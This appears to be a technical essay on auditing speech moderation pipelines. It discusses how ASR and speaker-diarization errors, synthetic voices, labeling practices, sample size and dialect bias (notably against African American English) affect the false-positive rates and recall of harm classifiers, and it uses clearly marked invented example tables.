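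Short pieces of text leave out context. *ToxBuster* (2023) measured the effect of adding context in typed game chat, where the average line has fewer than five words. The classifier's F1 score (out of 100) was 77.4 when it received each line alone, 78.9 with the same player's earlier lines and 81.7 with all players' earlier lines. Most of the gain came from what other players had written. A later paper on the same system, *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (2023), reports that identifying who wrote each line also helped. The game records the author of each typed line, so neither result shows what happens when speaker labels are wrong.

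Long or merged pieces have a different problem, because they contain more of the words that influence classifiers. One of these is "you", which was also among the influential words in the tweet study. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared language models that label online comments, after adjusting each to flag as many comments as human raters did. The models were still 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment that used "you" or a similar word at least four times as one that never did. For Detoxify the ratio was 3.2. People often say "you" in conversation, and merging three turns with two uses each produces a block with six. Merging could therefore raise the false-positive rate on speech, but this is an inference from written comments.

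### Measuring who said what

Diarization means working out which speaker said which words. It is necessary only when several people share a recording, as with body cameras, meeting-room microphones and phone calls mixed into one channel. A game that receives each player's headset audio as a separate stream does not need it unless two people share a microphone.

The usual measure is the diarization error rate (DER), which counts seconds:

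$$\text{DER} = \frac{T_{\text{missed}} + T_{\text{false}} + T_{\text{confused}}}{T_{\text{speech}}}$$

*T*<sub>missed</sub> is speech the system did not detect, *T*<sub>false</sub> is time it wrongly marked as speech, *T*<sub>confused</sub> is speech it credited to the wrong person, and *T*<sub>speech</sub> is all the speech in the recording. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a paper on keyboards and dictation, puts the diarization error rate (DER) at 10–20% for spontaneous conversation with overlapping speech, but this is a general statement, not a new measurement. In *InterviewBot* (2023), which used recorded college admission interviews, the most accurate transcription service had 27.3% diarization errors. Most came from filler words or from utterances the service had joined for no obvious reason.

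DER is based on speaking time, so short replies have very little effect on it. Saying "I will" takes about half a second. In ten minutes of speech, attributing those words to the wrong person adds less than 0.1% to DER, even if they were the answer to "Are you going to hurt him?"

Speaker-attributed WER counts words instead. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, cpWER. The program joins all the words the system credited to each speaker, tries every way of matching the system's speaker labels to the real speakers in the reference transcript, and keeps the match with the fewest word errors. Suppose two people say 100 words in total, and the system transcribes every word correctly but credits one five-word reply to the wrong person. One speaker has five words missing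 and the other has five extra, so cpWER is 10% while ordinary WER is zero.

cpWER keeps the best match between the system's speaker labels and the real speakers, so it doesn't count a consistent swap as an error. If the system swaps Ana and Ben throughout the conversation, cpWER is still zero, but every penalty goes to the wrong person. The auditor has to check separately that each label is linked to the right account.

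cpWER also ignores where one person's turns begin and end. Von Neumann and colleagues consider this a strength because these boundaries are often arbitrary. Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution*, describe two human transcriptions of the same phone calls that illustrate the point. One has capitals and full punctuation, and starts a new turn whenever the other person says anything, even "hmm". The other is in lower case with little punctuation and keeps an utterance together through interruptions. Both are legitimate transcripts, but a classifier that scores each turn would receive different text from them.

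An auditor can have a program reassign the system's speaker labels to minimize the errors, then compute cpWER again. The drop is a rough estimate of how much of the original cpWER came from wrong speaker labels.

### Evidence from police recordings

Police body cameras record several people through one microphone, often outdoors. In *Developing Speech Processing Pipelines for Police Accountability*, Field, Verma and colleagues (2023) tested ASR on 20 traffic stops. After further training on police recordings, their best model had a WER of 12–13% for officers and 44–49% for community members, who were farther from the camera and spoke in short utterances. A text classifier would therefore get a fairly accurate transcript of the officer's speech, but the community members' speech would have nearly one error for every two words.

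For those figures, people marked the start and end of each utterance by hand. When a program found the officer's speech instead, WER for officers rose from 12.8% to 31.5%. Missing and extra words made up 16.8 of the 18.7 added percentage points, which is consistent with the program dropping some of the officer's speech and including other people's. The program often labeled other speech near the camera as the officer's, and had trouble when a second officer was present.

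This evidence is now dated, but newer work has not replaced it. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) reports that software for separating voices worked with two speakers but struggled when three or more talked at once, which is common in the incidents that police managers most want to review. Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* that they know of no large public test set for body-camera audio. Their own test set has eight recordings lasting 31 minutes, only four of them from body cameras. They also found that removing background noise helps diarization (identifying who spoke when) but can make transcription worse, so their system uses a different version of the audio for each step.

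Police radio remains difficult even for recent ASR models. *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (Molloy, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports an average WER on Baltimore recordings of 48% for Whisper large-v2, 60% for the newer large-v3 and 68% for a Qwen model. Radio messages are short and full of codes, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the models transcribe conversations on body cameras.

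### Changing one thing at a time

No published study appears to have run a harm classifier on the same conversations with and without merged turns or mislabeled speakers. An operator can do this test with only reference transcripts and the existing classifier.

The auditor starts with transcripts that have correct words, punctuation, turns and speaker names. People who have listened to the audio decide which excerpts are harmful. The auditor then makes several copies of each transcript and changes one thing in each:

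- strip all punctuation
- convert everything to lower case
- merge neighboring turns by different speakers
- swap the speakers' names
- move every window boundary by half a window

The auditor keeps the same classifier and threshold throughout. Merging turns or moving the windows changes the pieces of text that the classifier scores, so the auditor should count whole excerpts and treat an excerpt as flagged if any part of it is flagged. Running the original text twice also helps, because a prompted language model may give different answers to the same text.

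The numbers below are invented. In this example, the classifier flags 20 of 1,000 harmless excerpts and 150 of 200 harmful excerpts in their original form.

| Version | Harmless: newly flagged | Harmless: no longer flagged | FPR | Harmful: lost | Harmful: newly caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 2.0% | – | – | 75.0% |
| Original, run again | 1 | 1 | 2.0% | 1 | 1 | 75.0% |
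| No punctuation | 14 | 4 | 3.0% | 9 | 3 | 72.0% |
| Lower case | 2 | 1 | 2.1% | 1 | 2 | 75.5% |
| Turns merged | 22 | 2 | 4.0% | 16 | 6 | 70.0% |
| Names swapped | 6 | 6 | 2.0% | 8 | 8 | 75.0% |
| Windows moved | 5 | 3 | 2.2% | 18 | 4 | 68.0% |

Merging turns raises the false positive rate the most, from 2% to 4%. Moving the windows barely affects that rate but causes the classifier to miss 18 harmful excerpts, a problem an auditor who counted only false positives would not have seen. Converting the text to lower case changes six verdicts, but rerunning the original changes four, so the difference could be chance.

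Swapping speaker names changed 28 verdicts but left both rates the same, because the changes in each direction cancelled out. The table therefore counts each direction separately. When names are swapped, the auditor should also record which speaker each flag names, because even if a classifier ignores names and gives identical verdicts, the system would still punish the wrong person.

If stripping punctuation were as likely to add a flag as to remove one, a split as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time, so the rise in false positives is probably real. A split as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur about 15% of the time, so the loss of recall might be due to chance. These figures assume that the excerpts are independent. If several come from one conversation, the auditor should resample whole conversations to estimate the uncertainty, as Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam did for their phone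 calls.

The last step is to make a copy with every change that occurs in the operator's real transcripts, because the faults can combine. "What does he say to you" is still easy to recognize as a question without its question mark, but if the software also merges it with the caller's answer, little remains to show that the caller is quoting someone else's insult.

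## Separating transcription errors from classifier errors

A false positive may come from the ASR software or from the classifier, and better ASR software doesn't correct the classifier's own mistakes. A paired test shows which of the two needs fixing.

### The paired test

People listen to each recording and decide whether it is harmful. The auditor then runs the classifier on the ASR transcript and again on the reference transcript, with the same threshold and settings, and sorts the harmless recordings into four cells. These counts are invented:

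| | Flagged on reference transcript | Not flagged on reference transcript | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged on ASR transcript | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| Not flagged on ASR transcript | 9 | 2,913 | 2,922 |
| Total | 63 | 2,937 | 3,000 |

In deployment, the classifier receives only ASR transcripts, and its false positive rate is 2.6% (78 out of 3,000). With perfect transcripts the rate would be 2.1% (63 out of 3,000), so perfect transcription would remove less than a fifth of the false positives.

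The 54 clips that the classifier flagged both times are its own errors. The game player's "He be killing me every round" could be one of them, because "killing" is in the reference transcript too. Fixing these errors means changing the classifier, its threshold or the policy it applies. Someone should listen to the clips again first, though, because a harmful clip mislabeled "harmless" would probably also be among them.

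The 24 clips flagged only on the ASR transcript are cases of transcription error, like the "beach towel" that became a "bitch towel", and the operator should address them by working on the ASR software. The two transcripts may also differ in punctuation and speaker labels, so the auditor should correct one kind of fault at a time in a copy of the ASR transcript. In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) corrected only the nouns, only the verbs or only the names in faulty transcripts, then had language models summarize meetings or answer questions from them. Correcting names usually brought the most improvement for the number of words changed. An auditor testing a safety classifier could start with harm words and negations.

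In the 9 clips flagged only on the reference transcript, a transcription error hid a classifier error. Suppose a player says "I'm going to murder this boss" and the software writes "I'm going to merge this bus". The classifier lets the clip through only because the transcript is wrong. If the operator installs better ASR software, these 9 false positives will appear, while the 24 will disappear.

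The remaining 2,913 clips need no repair. Many of their transcripts will still contain wrong words that made no difference to the verdict.

As with the swapped speaker names, the overall rates don't show all the changes. The two FPRs differ by only 15 clips, but 33 verdicts changed. Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues (2023), in *Back Transcription as a Method for Evaluating Robustness of Natural Language Understanding*, make the same objection to comparing overall accuracy. They tested a model that identifies what users want from a voice assistant. On 2,974 commands, transcription turned 176 right answers into wrong ones and 16 wrong answers into right ones, so the drop in accuracy reflects only the net loss of 160.

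The difference between the two FPRs is probably not due to chance. Under the test used earlier for punctuation, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 24 to 9 only about 1.4% of the time.

Harmful clips need the same comparison. Suppose the auditor also has 300 harmful clips, and the classifier catches 180 from both transcripts, 33 from only the reference transcript and 6 from only the ASR transcript. Recall is then 62% with the ASR transcripts used in service and 71% with the reference transcripts. In this example, transcription errors lower recall by nine percentage points but raise the FPR by only half a point.

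Keeping the classifier's scores as well as its verdicts helps separate the two types of error. A score that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 and one that moves from 0.05 to 0.95 both cross a threshold of 0.5, but only the larger change is good evidence that a transcription error changed the meaning.

### Labeling harm from the audio

Annotators have to label harm from the recording. If they work from the ASR transcript and the software has written "call you" as "kill you", they will label the phrase a threat, and the classifier's false positive will count as a correct flag.

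Listening also lets annotators judge the voice. For *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Meta's dataset and classifier, annotators labeled 20,000 clips each in English and Spanish. They recorded whether the harm lay in particular words or in the effect on the listener, such as an aggressive tone or a veiled threat. One example in the guidelines, "it would be a shame if something happened to your family", contains no word that a word list would catch.

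When Bell and colleagues relabeled part of this dataset, annotators judged the audio before seeing the ASR transcript, which they then corrected. This keeps ASR errors from influencing the harm label, but not the reference transcript. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) found that many wrong words made sense in context and sounded like the right ones, and it questions whether human checking is an adequate safeguard. A person correcting a fluent transcript may miss a plausible mistake, which makes the reference and ASR transcripts look more alike than they should. Having someone else transcribe a sample from scratch would show how often this happens.

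Some clips need a label for "impossible to tell". The MuTox annotators chose "Cannot say" for 547 English clips and 391 Spanish ones. In one clip that Bell's team could not decide on, the speaker says "We are gonna have a talk, you and me" and adds an insult that might be a joke. If annotators had to answer yes or no, they would label such clips harmful or harmless more or less at random. It is better to leave them out of the FPR and report separately how many the classifier flags. Longer excerpts should leave fewer undecided cases, since these clips last only two to eight seconds.

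The "Cannot say" label accounts for only part of the disagreement. Bell's three annotators for each language initially agreed unanimously about harm in just 66% of clips, and settled most of the other labels by majority vote, review and discussion. They were also told not to guess who was speaking, so they usually marked reclaimed slurs as "Cannot say". The researchers acknowledge that this may skew the labels for some dialects, in addition to any bias the annotators have about dialect.

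Raters who know they are looking for harm may also overreport it. Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, asked five raters to judge 60 spoken dialogues written to be safe, and on average each rater called 15% of them unsafe. In a paired test, such labels would count some false positives as correct flags and make the FPR look too low. Ivry and Watanabe also told the raters to count unsafe content in either the audio or the transcript. A paired test needs a different rule, because a threat introduced by an ASR error must not count as harm.

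### Labels that come from ASR

Labeling by ear is slow and exposes people to abuse, so developers often automate it. *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (Liu, Nandwana and colleagues, 2024) describes a Roblox pipeline that cuts voice chat into pieces, transcribes them with Whisper and runs a text classifier on the transcripts. The classifier's output becomes the training label for a separate model that works from the audio. The team labeled 4,080 hours of English speech for training this way, without human annotation.

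These labels are useful for training, where a large quantity of data can make up for some errors, but they would be useless for auditing the same pipeline. If the labels and the flags come from the same ASR software, classifier and threshold, they always agree, so the FPR is 0% and recall is 100% however bad the system is. Labels from a different pipeline with similar weaknesses cause a milder version of this problem. For example, if both ASR systems transcribe "beach" as a swear word, the audit records a correct detection of profanity.

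Roblox wrote in 2024 that it did not trust machine labels for final validation, and people labeled the test sets in its researchers' study. Roblox (2026) trained the latest version of its model on 250,000 hours of machine-labeled speech and 29,000 hours of human-labeled speech, but still evaluated it only on human labels. Recall, weighted by how much each language is used in Roblox voice chat, was 61% at a false positive rate of 1%.

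In the earlier study, German and Portuguese were an exception. The team had no human labels for the validation data in these languages, so it used the pipeline's labels to choose the best version of each model. The final test still used human labels, but the selection favored versions that agreed with the pipeline.

Machine labels could also pass on consistent transcription errors. If the ASR software often transcribes one group's pronunciation of an ordinary word as a swear word, the audio model will learn to classify that pronunciation as profane. This is an inference from how the pipeline works, and the Roblox team did not measure it. Human-labeled test data would reveal the problem only if it included enough speakers from that group.

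The choice of clips can favor a classifier even when people do all the labeling. Costa-jussà's team chose likely harmless clips from those that Detoxify had scored below 0.5 in every category. Any test of Detoxify on this dataset therefore includes some clips that it had already classified as harmless. To measure the false positive rate, an auditor should draw harmless clips at random from the service, without using any classifier's scores.

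### Real and synthetic voices

Recordings of real threats are hard to collect and share, so many researchers use synthetic speech. Kubis and colleagues propose back-transcription, which needs only written text. A text-to-speech program reads each sentence aloud, ASR software transcribes the audio, and the auditor compares the model's output on the original sentence with its output on the transcript. The original sentence serves as the reference transcript and keeps its existing label. Kubis's team used commands to a voice assistant, but labeled threats and harmless remarks would also work. *AudioGuard* reports that adding a similar step of speech synthesis and transcription improved its text classifier's accuracy on spoken content.

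Synthetic speech gives similar results to recordings in some tests, but it is easier to transcribe. Kubis's team repeated their synthetic-speech experiment with recordings of more than a hundred people in homes and offices. They scored how well the models withstood transcription errors on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scores for the two kinds of speech differed by 0.03 on average and by at most 0.08. Whisper's word error rate was 16% on the recordings and 11–12% on the synthetic speech.

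*An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares classification of human and synthetic speech. Ten people read 300 texts aloud, some hateful and some not, and a program synthesized the same texts. A cascade, which transcribed the audio with Whisper and then classified the transcript, was correct on 77% of the human recordings and 75% of the synthetic ones. The readers sat in silent rooms with a script, so the result does not cover hesitations, background noise or people talking over each other. The study also reports results for "gold text" and "ASR text", but these labels refer to the text used to train the classifier. Both sets of results come from classifying Whisper transcripts, so they do not show how the same classifier performs on correct transcripts.

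The text-to-speech program also makes mistakes. An annotator listened to a sample of Kubis's synthetic clips whose transcripts differed from the original text. In about 15% of them, the audio was closer to the transcript than to the original, so the synthetic voice had probably misread the sentence. The ASR software can also hide a misreading by writing the expected text. In *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors in Chinese News* (2026), listeners confirmed that one text-to-speech program had misread the text in 55 clips, and the ASR software hid the error in 46 of them. The researchers had looked for difficult cases, so this is not a typical rate, but it shows that somebody has to listen to synthetic clips too.

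Back-transcription is most useful for testing particular words with little effort, or for finding how much noise a classifier can tolerate. Shapira and colleagues added echo and office sounds to synthetic speech at increasing levels and found that meeting summaries did not get significantly worse until WER reached about 20%. Back-transcription is a poor way to test dialect unless the synthetic voice speaks the dialect convincingly. Both voices that Kubis's team used came from recordings of a single speaker.

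### How many clips to test

Suppose an audit of 300 harmless clips produces no false positives. The true FPR could still be above zero. If it is *p*, and the clips are independent, the probability of seeing no false positives in *n* clips is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper end of a 95% confidence bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

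With 300 clips the bound is 1%, so the audit can rule out an FPR much higher than 1% but cannot show that the FPR is lower. To support a claim of 0.1%, the auditor would need 3,000 harmless clips with no false positives.

Repeated speakers weaken the result, because a classifier that accepts one remark from a speaker will probably accept the next. A standard correction replaces *n* with a smaller effective number:

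$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of clips from each speaker and *ρ* is the correlation between verdicts on the same speaker's clips, from 0 to 1. If the 300 clips come from 30 people and *ρ* is 0.2, the effective number of clips is about 107 and the bound rises to 2.8%. If each speaker's clips always got the same verdict, the effective number would be 30 and the bound would be about 10%.

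If an audit finds some false positives, the auditor can account for speakers who appear more than once by resampling whole speakers. Ivry and Watanabe similarly resampled whole dialogues because their test items were variants of the same 100 conversations. Resampling doesn't help if the audit found no false positives, because every new sample will also contain none.

The paired test needs more clips than a simple estimate of the FPR, because only clips whose verdict changes show the effect of transcription. If transcription changes the verdict on 1% of harmless clips, 300 clips will yield about three changes, too few to show which direction is more common. A sample of 3,000 will yield about 30. The auditor needs about this many clips from every group of speakers the audit is meant to cover. If a sample of 3,000 includes 60 AAE speakers with one clip each, finding no false positives among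 them rules out only an FPR above about 5% for that group.

### An early comparison

Ghosh, Lepcha and colleagues (2021) ran an early version of this comparison in *DeToxy*, using English speech from 11 public datasets. Their text classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.934 on human transcripts and 0.724 to 0.744 on transcripts from three versions of an ASR system. The macro-F1 of a classifier trained on Civil Comments, the collection of written comments, fell from 0.801 to between 0.674 and 0.682.

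Those losses are large, but they came from transcripts with an average WER of 27% to 43%. Many current systems do much better on clear speech, though error rates this high still occur, as in the police recordings described earlier. Macro-F1 combines false positives and missed harm into one score, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two the transcription errors made worse.

A second test set, made up entirely of harmless clips containing words often found in abuse, should have shown whether transcription errors added false positives. The main classifier's macro-F1 was 0.492 on human transcripts and 0.474 to 0.484 on ASR transcripts, but macro-F1 is a poor measure when every clip is harmless. By the usual formula, a classifier that makes even one false positive on such a set cannot score above 0.5, and small differences just below that limit can represent sizable changes in the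 false positive rate. Two of the audio models in the study scored 0.510 and 0.540, which suggests that the team calculated the score differently. The results therefore leave the question open.

### Clips that mention social groups

Bell and colleagues come closest to a paired test of harm classifiers on natural speech. They studied a fault that researchers had already found in classifiers of written text. Abuse often names women, gay people, Muslims or other groups, so a classifier trained on it can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse. Such a classifier might flag "He was a very bad person, killed many Jews" because it mentions Jews, even though the sentence condemns a killer. Bell's team cites a 2018 paper by Lucas Dixon and others for this explanation and follows its method of measuring the false positive rate on clips that mention a group.

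The researchers used 1,954 English and Spanish clips from the MuTox test data. For each language, three annotators labeled harm and group mentions, and they had to correct 21% of the transcripts. The team then compared four classifiers, setting the thresholds of the three trained models so that their precision matched the word list's on separate data:

| Classifier | Input | FPR when a clip mentions a group |
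|---|---|---|
| ETOX, a word list | ASR transcript | High, and higher than on other clips |
| Detoxify | ASR transcript | Low, and lower than on other clips |
| MuTox-ASR | ASR transcript | High, and higher than on other clips |
| MuTox | Audio and ASR transcript | Low, and lower than on other clips |

When the researchers replaced the ASR transcripts with corrected ones, the text-based classifiers performed slightly better overall, but their false positive rate on clips that mention a group barely changed. The researchers conclude that the bias comes from the classifiers and that improving transcription is unlikely to reduce it much.

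This is probably right for these clips. A word list that flags "killed" will flag it even in a perfect transcript, so most of the false positives would be clips flagged both before and after correction. The test is limited, though, because 79% of the transcripts needed no correction, so their verdicts could not change. If correction halved the FPR on the other 21%, from 10% to 5%, the overall rate would fall by only about one percentage point. A count of changed verdicts among the roughly 410 corrected clips would have been more informative. The researchers did no significance tests and describe the work as exploratory.

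The conclusion also does not extend to dialect, because the study sorted clips by whom the speaker mentioned, not by who was speaking. A person with a standard accent who says "Muslim" will usually get an accurate transcript, while an AAE speaker may get a poor one without mentioning any group. Transcription errors could matter most in cases like the second. Bell's team makes a similar point about languages with little ASR training data, where better transcription might do more to reduce bias.

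The researchers also conclude that access to the audio reduces bias, but their results are mixed. The best evidence is the comparison between MuTox, which receives the audio, and MuTox-ASR, which has the same training but does not receive it. MuTox-ASR had a higher FPR on clips that mentioned women than on clips that mentioned no group, while MuTox had a lower one. MuTox also had no false positives on clips that mentioned Muslims. But both had a raised FPR on clips that mentioned Black people, and a still higher one on clips that mentioned white people.

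Detoxify complicates this explanation. It uses only text, yet its FPR was also low and also fell when a clip mentioned a group, so a classifier does not need audio to avoid this fault. Costa-jussà's team may have lowered Detoxify's FPR by including some harmless clips that it had already scored as harmless. But the team also included clips that Detoxify had scored as toxic and people then judged harmless, which would raise its FPR, so the net effect is unclear.

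MuTox had a low false positive rate but also the lowest F1 score of the four, and a classifier can always reduce its false positives by flagging less. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, the study of voice agents, found that adding the audio detectably changed how often agents held back on harmless calls in only one of 23 systems.

Bell's team also reports a false positive rate of zero for Detoxify and MuTox on the clips that annotators could not classify. "False positive" is the wrong term, because nobody knows whether these clips were harmful. There were also only 48 clips, 40 marked "Cannot say" and 8 on which the annotators never agreed. By the 3/*n* rule, zero flags in 48 clips is compatible with a true flag rate as high as about 6%.

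### When a good transcript weakens detection

Ivry and Watanabe studied transcripts with far fewer errors than those in *DeToxy*. They took 100 safe dialogues of 3 to 10 turns and had GPT-4o write unsafe versions, changing a single turn in each. The changes covered eight categories of harm at five levels of severity, and a text-to-speech program voiced the new turns. This produced 24,000 unsafe dialogues. They then asked language models to score every dialogue, safe and unsafe, from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

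One of these judges was a text-only Llama model. Its "sensitivity" was 0.457 with the exact words, 0.282 with transcripts from a large Whisper model and 0.288 with transcripts from a small one. The word error rate was only 1.5% to 3.0% on safe turns and 2.0% to 5.3% on unsafe turns.

Sensitivity usually means recall, but Ivry and Watanabe use the word for a drop in the average score:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \min_{i=1,\dots,5}\,(s_0 - s_i)$$

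Here *s*<sub>0</sub> is the average score of the safe dialogues and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the average score at severity level *i*. With exact transcripts, an unsafe turn lowered the average score by 0.457 even at the level where the judge reacted least. With Whisper transcripts, it lowered the score by less than 0.29, so the judge distinguished harmful dialogues from safe ones less clearly. These differences are not detection rates, because the study set no threshold and therefore measured neither recall nor the FPR.

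The study also uses "specificity" in an unusual way. The term normally means the share of harmless items that a test correctly leaves alone, which is 1 minus the FPR. Here it means the share of the ten possible pairs of severity levels that the judge put in the right order. This share fell only slightly, from 0.941 to 0.924 and 0.918, but that does not mean that false positives barely increased.

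The researchers suggest that sensitivity dropped because small transcription errors erased the few words that made a turn unsafe. That would mean transcription hid the harm, but the design allows other explanations. Sensitivity is a difference between two averages, so it also falls if transcription makes the safe dialogues look worse. The researchers also chose the best of five prompts for each kind of transcript. The Llama judge used one prompt for the exact words and another for both sets of Whisper transcripts, so part of the drop could come from the change of prompt.

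The similar results for the two Whisper models are another reason for caution. The small model made 2.7 times as many errors on unsafe turns as the large one, yet the judge's sensitivity was almost the same. If lost words explained the whole effect, sensitivity should have been lower with the small model. Something both sets of transcripts share, such as their formatting or the new prompt, may account for some of the effect.

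Other judges reacted differently. When Gemini 2.5 Flash worked only from text, its sensitivity fell from 0.08 with the exact words to 0.015 with transcripts from the large Whisper model and slightly below zero with those from the small one. MiniCPM-o's sensitivity rose from −0.127 with the exact words to 0.226 with the large model and 0.213 with the small one. A negative value means that, for at least one level of severity, the judge scored unsafe dialogues as safer on average than the safe ones. An operator therefore cannot assume that transcripts with a low WER are good enough for its classifier, or that a result from one classifier will hold for another.

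Transcription error rates may also depend on the kind of harm discussed. The small Whisper model had a WER of 7.3% on turns about self-harm and 4.1% on turns about violence. Synthetic voices read these turns, which a language model wrote, and real speech would probably produce more errors. Pooling every category in an audit could hide such differences.

The position of the unsafe turn also affected the score. With exact transcripts, the Llama judge's sensitivity differed by an average of 0.310 between dialogues where the unsafe turn came last and those where it came first. For Qwen2-Audio given only the transcript, the difference was about 0.03. Both transcripts in a paired test have the harmful remark in the same place, so position alone cannot make their scores differ. Position can still make the results misleading if the test clips all begin with the harmful remark but the service scores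 overlapping windows, where the same remark comes last in one window and first in a later one. The auditor should cut the test recordings exactly as the service does and note where the harm occurs in each window.

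## Testing for false positives on dialect

The paired test shows how many false positives come from transcription, but not which speakers they affect. A classifier that treats features of a dialect as signs of harm will flag that dialect's speakers too often, even when the transcripts are perfect. An auditor can test for this by measuring the false positive rate separately for each group of speakers and comparing scores for sentences that differ only in dialect.

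### How dialect raises a harm score

A classifier can learn a bias from its training labels, because annotators who don't know a dialect may mistake it for rudeness. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "You're a fool", which white readers may take as an insult but is often friendly teasing among African Americans. If annotators label enough such remarks as toxic, the classifier learns to do the same.

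Reclaimed slurs cause a similar mistake. Many Black speakers use forms of the n-word without hostility, but a classifier's training data may contain the word mostly in abuse. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of a sentence about friends who stay on the porch and never go in the house. Perspective, the commercial detector, scored the standard version 0.24 and a version with the reclaimed word 0.79. The second version also spelled "never" as "neva", so the slur may not explain the whole difference.

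Spelling alone can greatly change a sentence's toxicity score. "I can't forget you" scored 0.04 on Perspective and 0.03 on Detoxify. When Resende's team respelled it as "Cant fuhgit you", the scores rose to 0.24 and 0.76. At a threshold of 0.5, Detoxify would flag this expression of affection because of its spelling.

A classifier may also react to grammar. Besides the missing "is" and the habitual *be*, AAE has double negatives such as "ain't nobody". It can also use "his ass" to mean "him", as in "I divorced his ass", an example from the study by Dorn and colleagues. A word list counts the phrase as profanity, although in AAE it works much like a pronoun.

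### What the 2019 studies found

Maarten Sap and four colleagues published the best-known study of biased labels in 2019. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), they found that features of African American English (AAE) were correlated with toxic labels in widely used hate-speech datasets, and that models trained on those datasets learned the association. The models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet "offensive" if it was in AAE or if the person who wrote it identified as African American.

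That correlation doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, since the AAE tweets might have been ruder. To test the labeling itself, Sap's team told some annotators a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. These annotators were significantly less likely to call the tweet offensive. Because the tweets were the same, at least part of the problem lay in how annotators read them.

The experiment doesn't show which label was right. Some annotators may have understood the tweet better once they knew the dialect, while others may have held back for fear of seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that prompting annotators this way is tricky. An audit is safer with annotators who speak the dialect and don't need the hint.

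Choosing annotators by race is not enough, because their beliefs can bias the labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a follow-up by Sap and others, annotators' race did not affect how they rated AAE posts, but those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the posts as racist. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that the same annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Labels from such annotators could teach a classifier to flag Black speakers too often and to miss abuse aimed at them.

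Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, checked whether the problem was confined to one dataset. They trained classifiers on five sets of labeled tweets, and for every set the classifiers predicted abuse substantially more often for AAE than for standard English. One careless group of annotators is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But they didn't measure how often the predictions were wrong, so a real difference in rudeness could account for some of the gap.

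Better labels might not fully solve the problem. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites 2019 research that put the false positive rate for African American English (AAE) as high as 46%, and argues that a model can learn a false link between AAE and abuse even from perfect labels. Suppose that half the abusive tweets in a training set are in AAE but only a tenth of the harmless ones are. Even if every label is correct, dialect will still help the classifier predict which tweets are labeled abusive.

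Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, examined which parts of AAE affect hate-speech classifiers. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite that work as evidence that differences in both grammar and word choice can change a classifier's output. Training a classifier to recognize a few reclaimed words will therefore not help speakers it flags because of their grammar.

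### Interviews and video captions

The studies by Sap, Davidson and Harris all used tweets, while Resende and colleagues also included speech. They scored four collections of text with six tools. Three of the tools measure toxicity (Perspective, Detoxify and a version of Detoxify meant to reduce bias), and the other three measure sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative.

Two of the collections are human transcripts of interviews, one with African American speakers from several regions and the other with white speakers from central Ohio. The third consists of YouTube's automatic captions for 634 single-speaker film reviews, and the fourth contains 500 tweets. The captions are the only ASR output, so they most closely match what a cascaded system would classify.

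For each utterance, the researchers counted expressions listed in *Black Talk*, a dictionary of African American English with more than 1,800 entries. They then used regression to estimate how the count affected the score. To control for grammar, they included the number of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. To control for vocabulary, they used software that sorts words into categories such as swearing, negation and informal language. The table gives the estimated effect of AAE expressions after those controls, with positive numbers meaning higher toxicity:

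| Text | Perspective | Detoxify | Detoxify, reduced-bias version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.22 | 0.18 | Not significant |
| YouTube captions | 0.25 | Not significant | 0.13 |
| Interviews | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The team also repeated its analyses after removing utterances that contained any of 363 swear words, and the results did not change significantly. Ordinary swearing is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

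To control for meaning, the researchers took utterances with very high and very low scores and used a language model to find pairs that meant roughly the same thing. In the interviews, the worse-scoring utterance had more AAE expressions in 187 of 243 pairs (77%) and fewer in 30 (12%). The gap was much smaller in the captions, where the worse-scoring utterance had more in 272 of 568 pairs (48%) and fewer in 209 (37%). These counts pool all six tools, so they include sentiment as well as toxicity. Longer utterances also have more room for both dictionary expressions and negative words.

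The figures Resende and colleagues report don't clearly support their conclusion that bias was weaker in interviews than online. Perspective's estimate was largest for the interviews, and the interview pairs were also the most lopsided. But the estimates aren't directly comparable across collections, because the researchers rescaled the counts within each one. The interview estimate of 0.33 describes the change from the lowest to the highest count in the interviews, and the highest count among the tweets may have been quite different.

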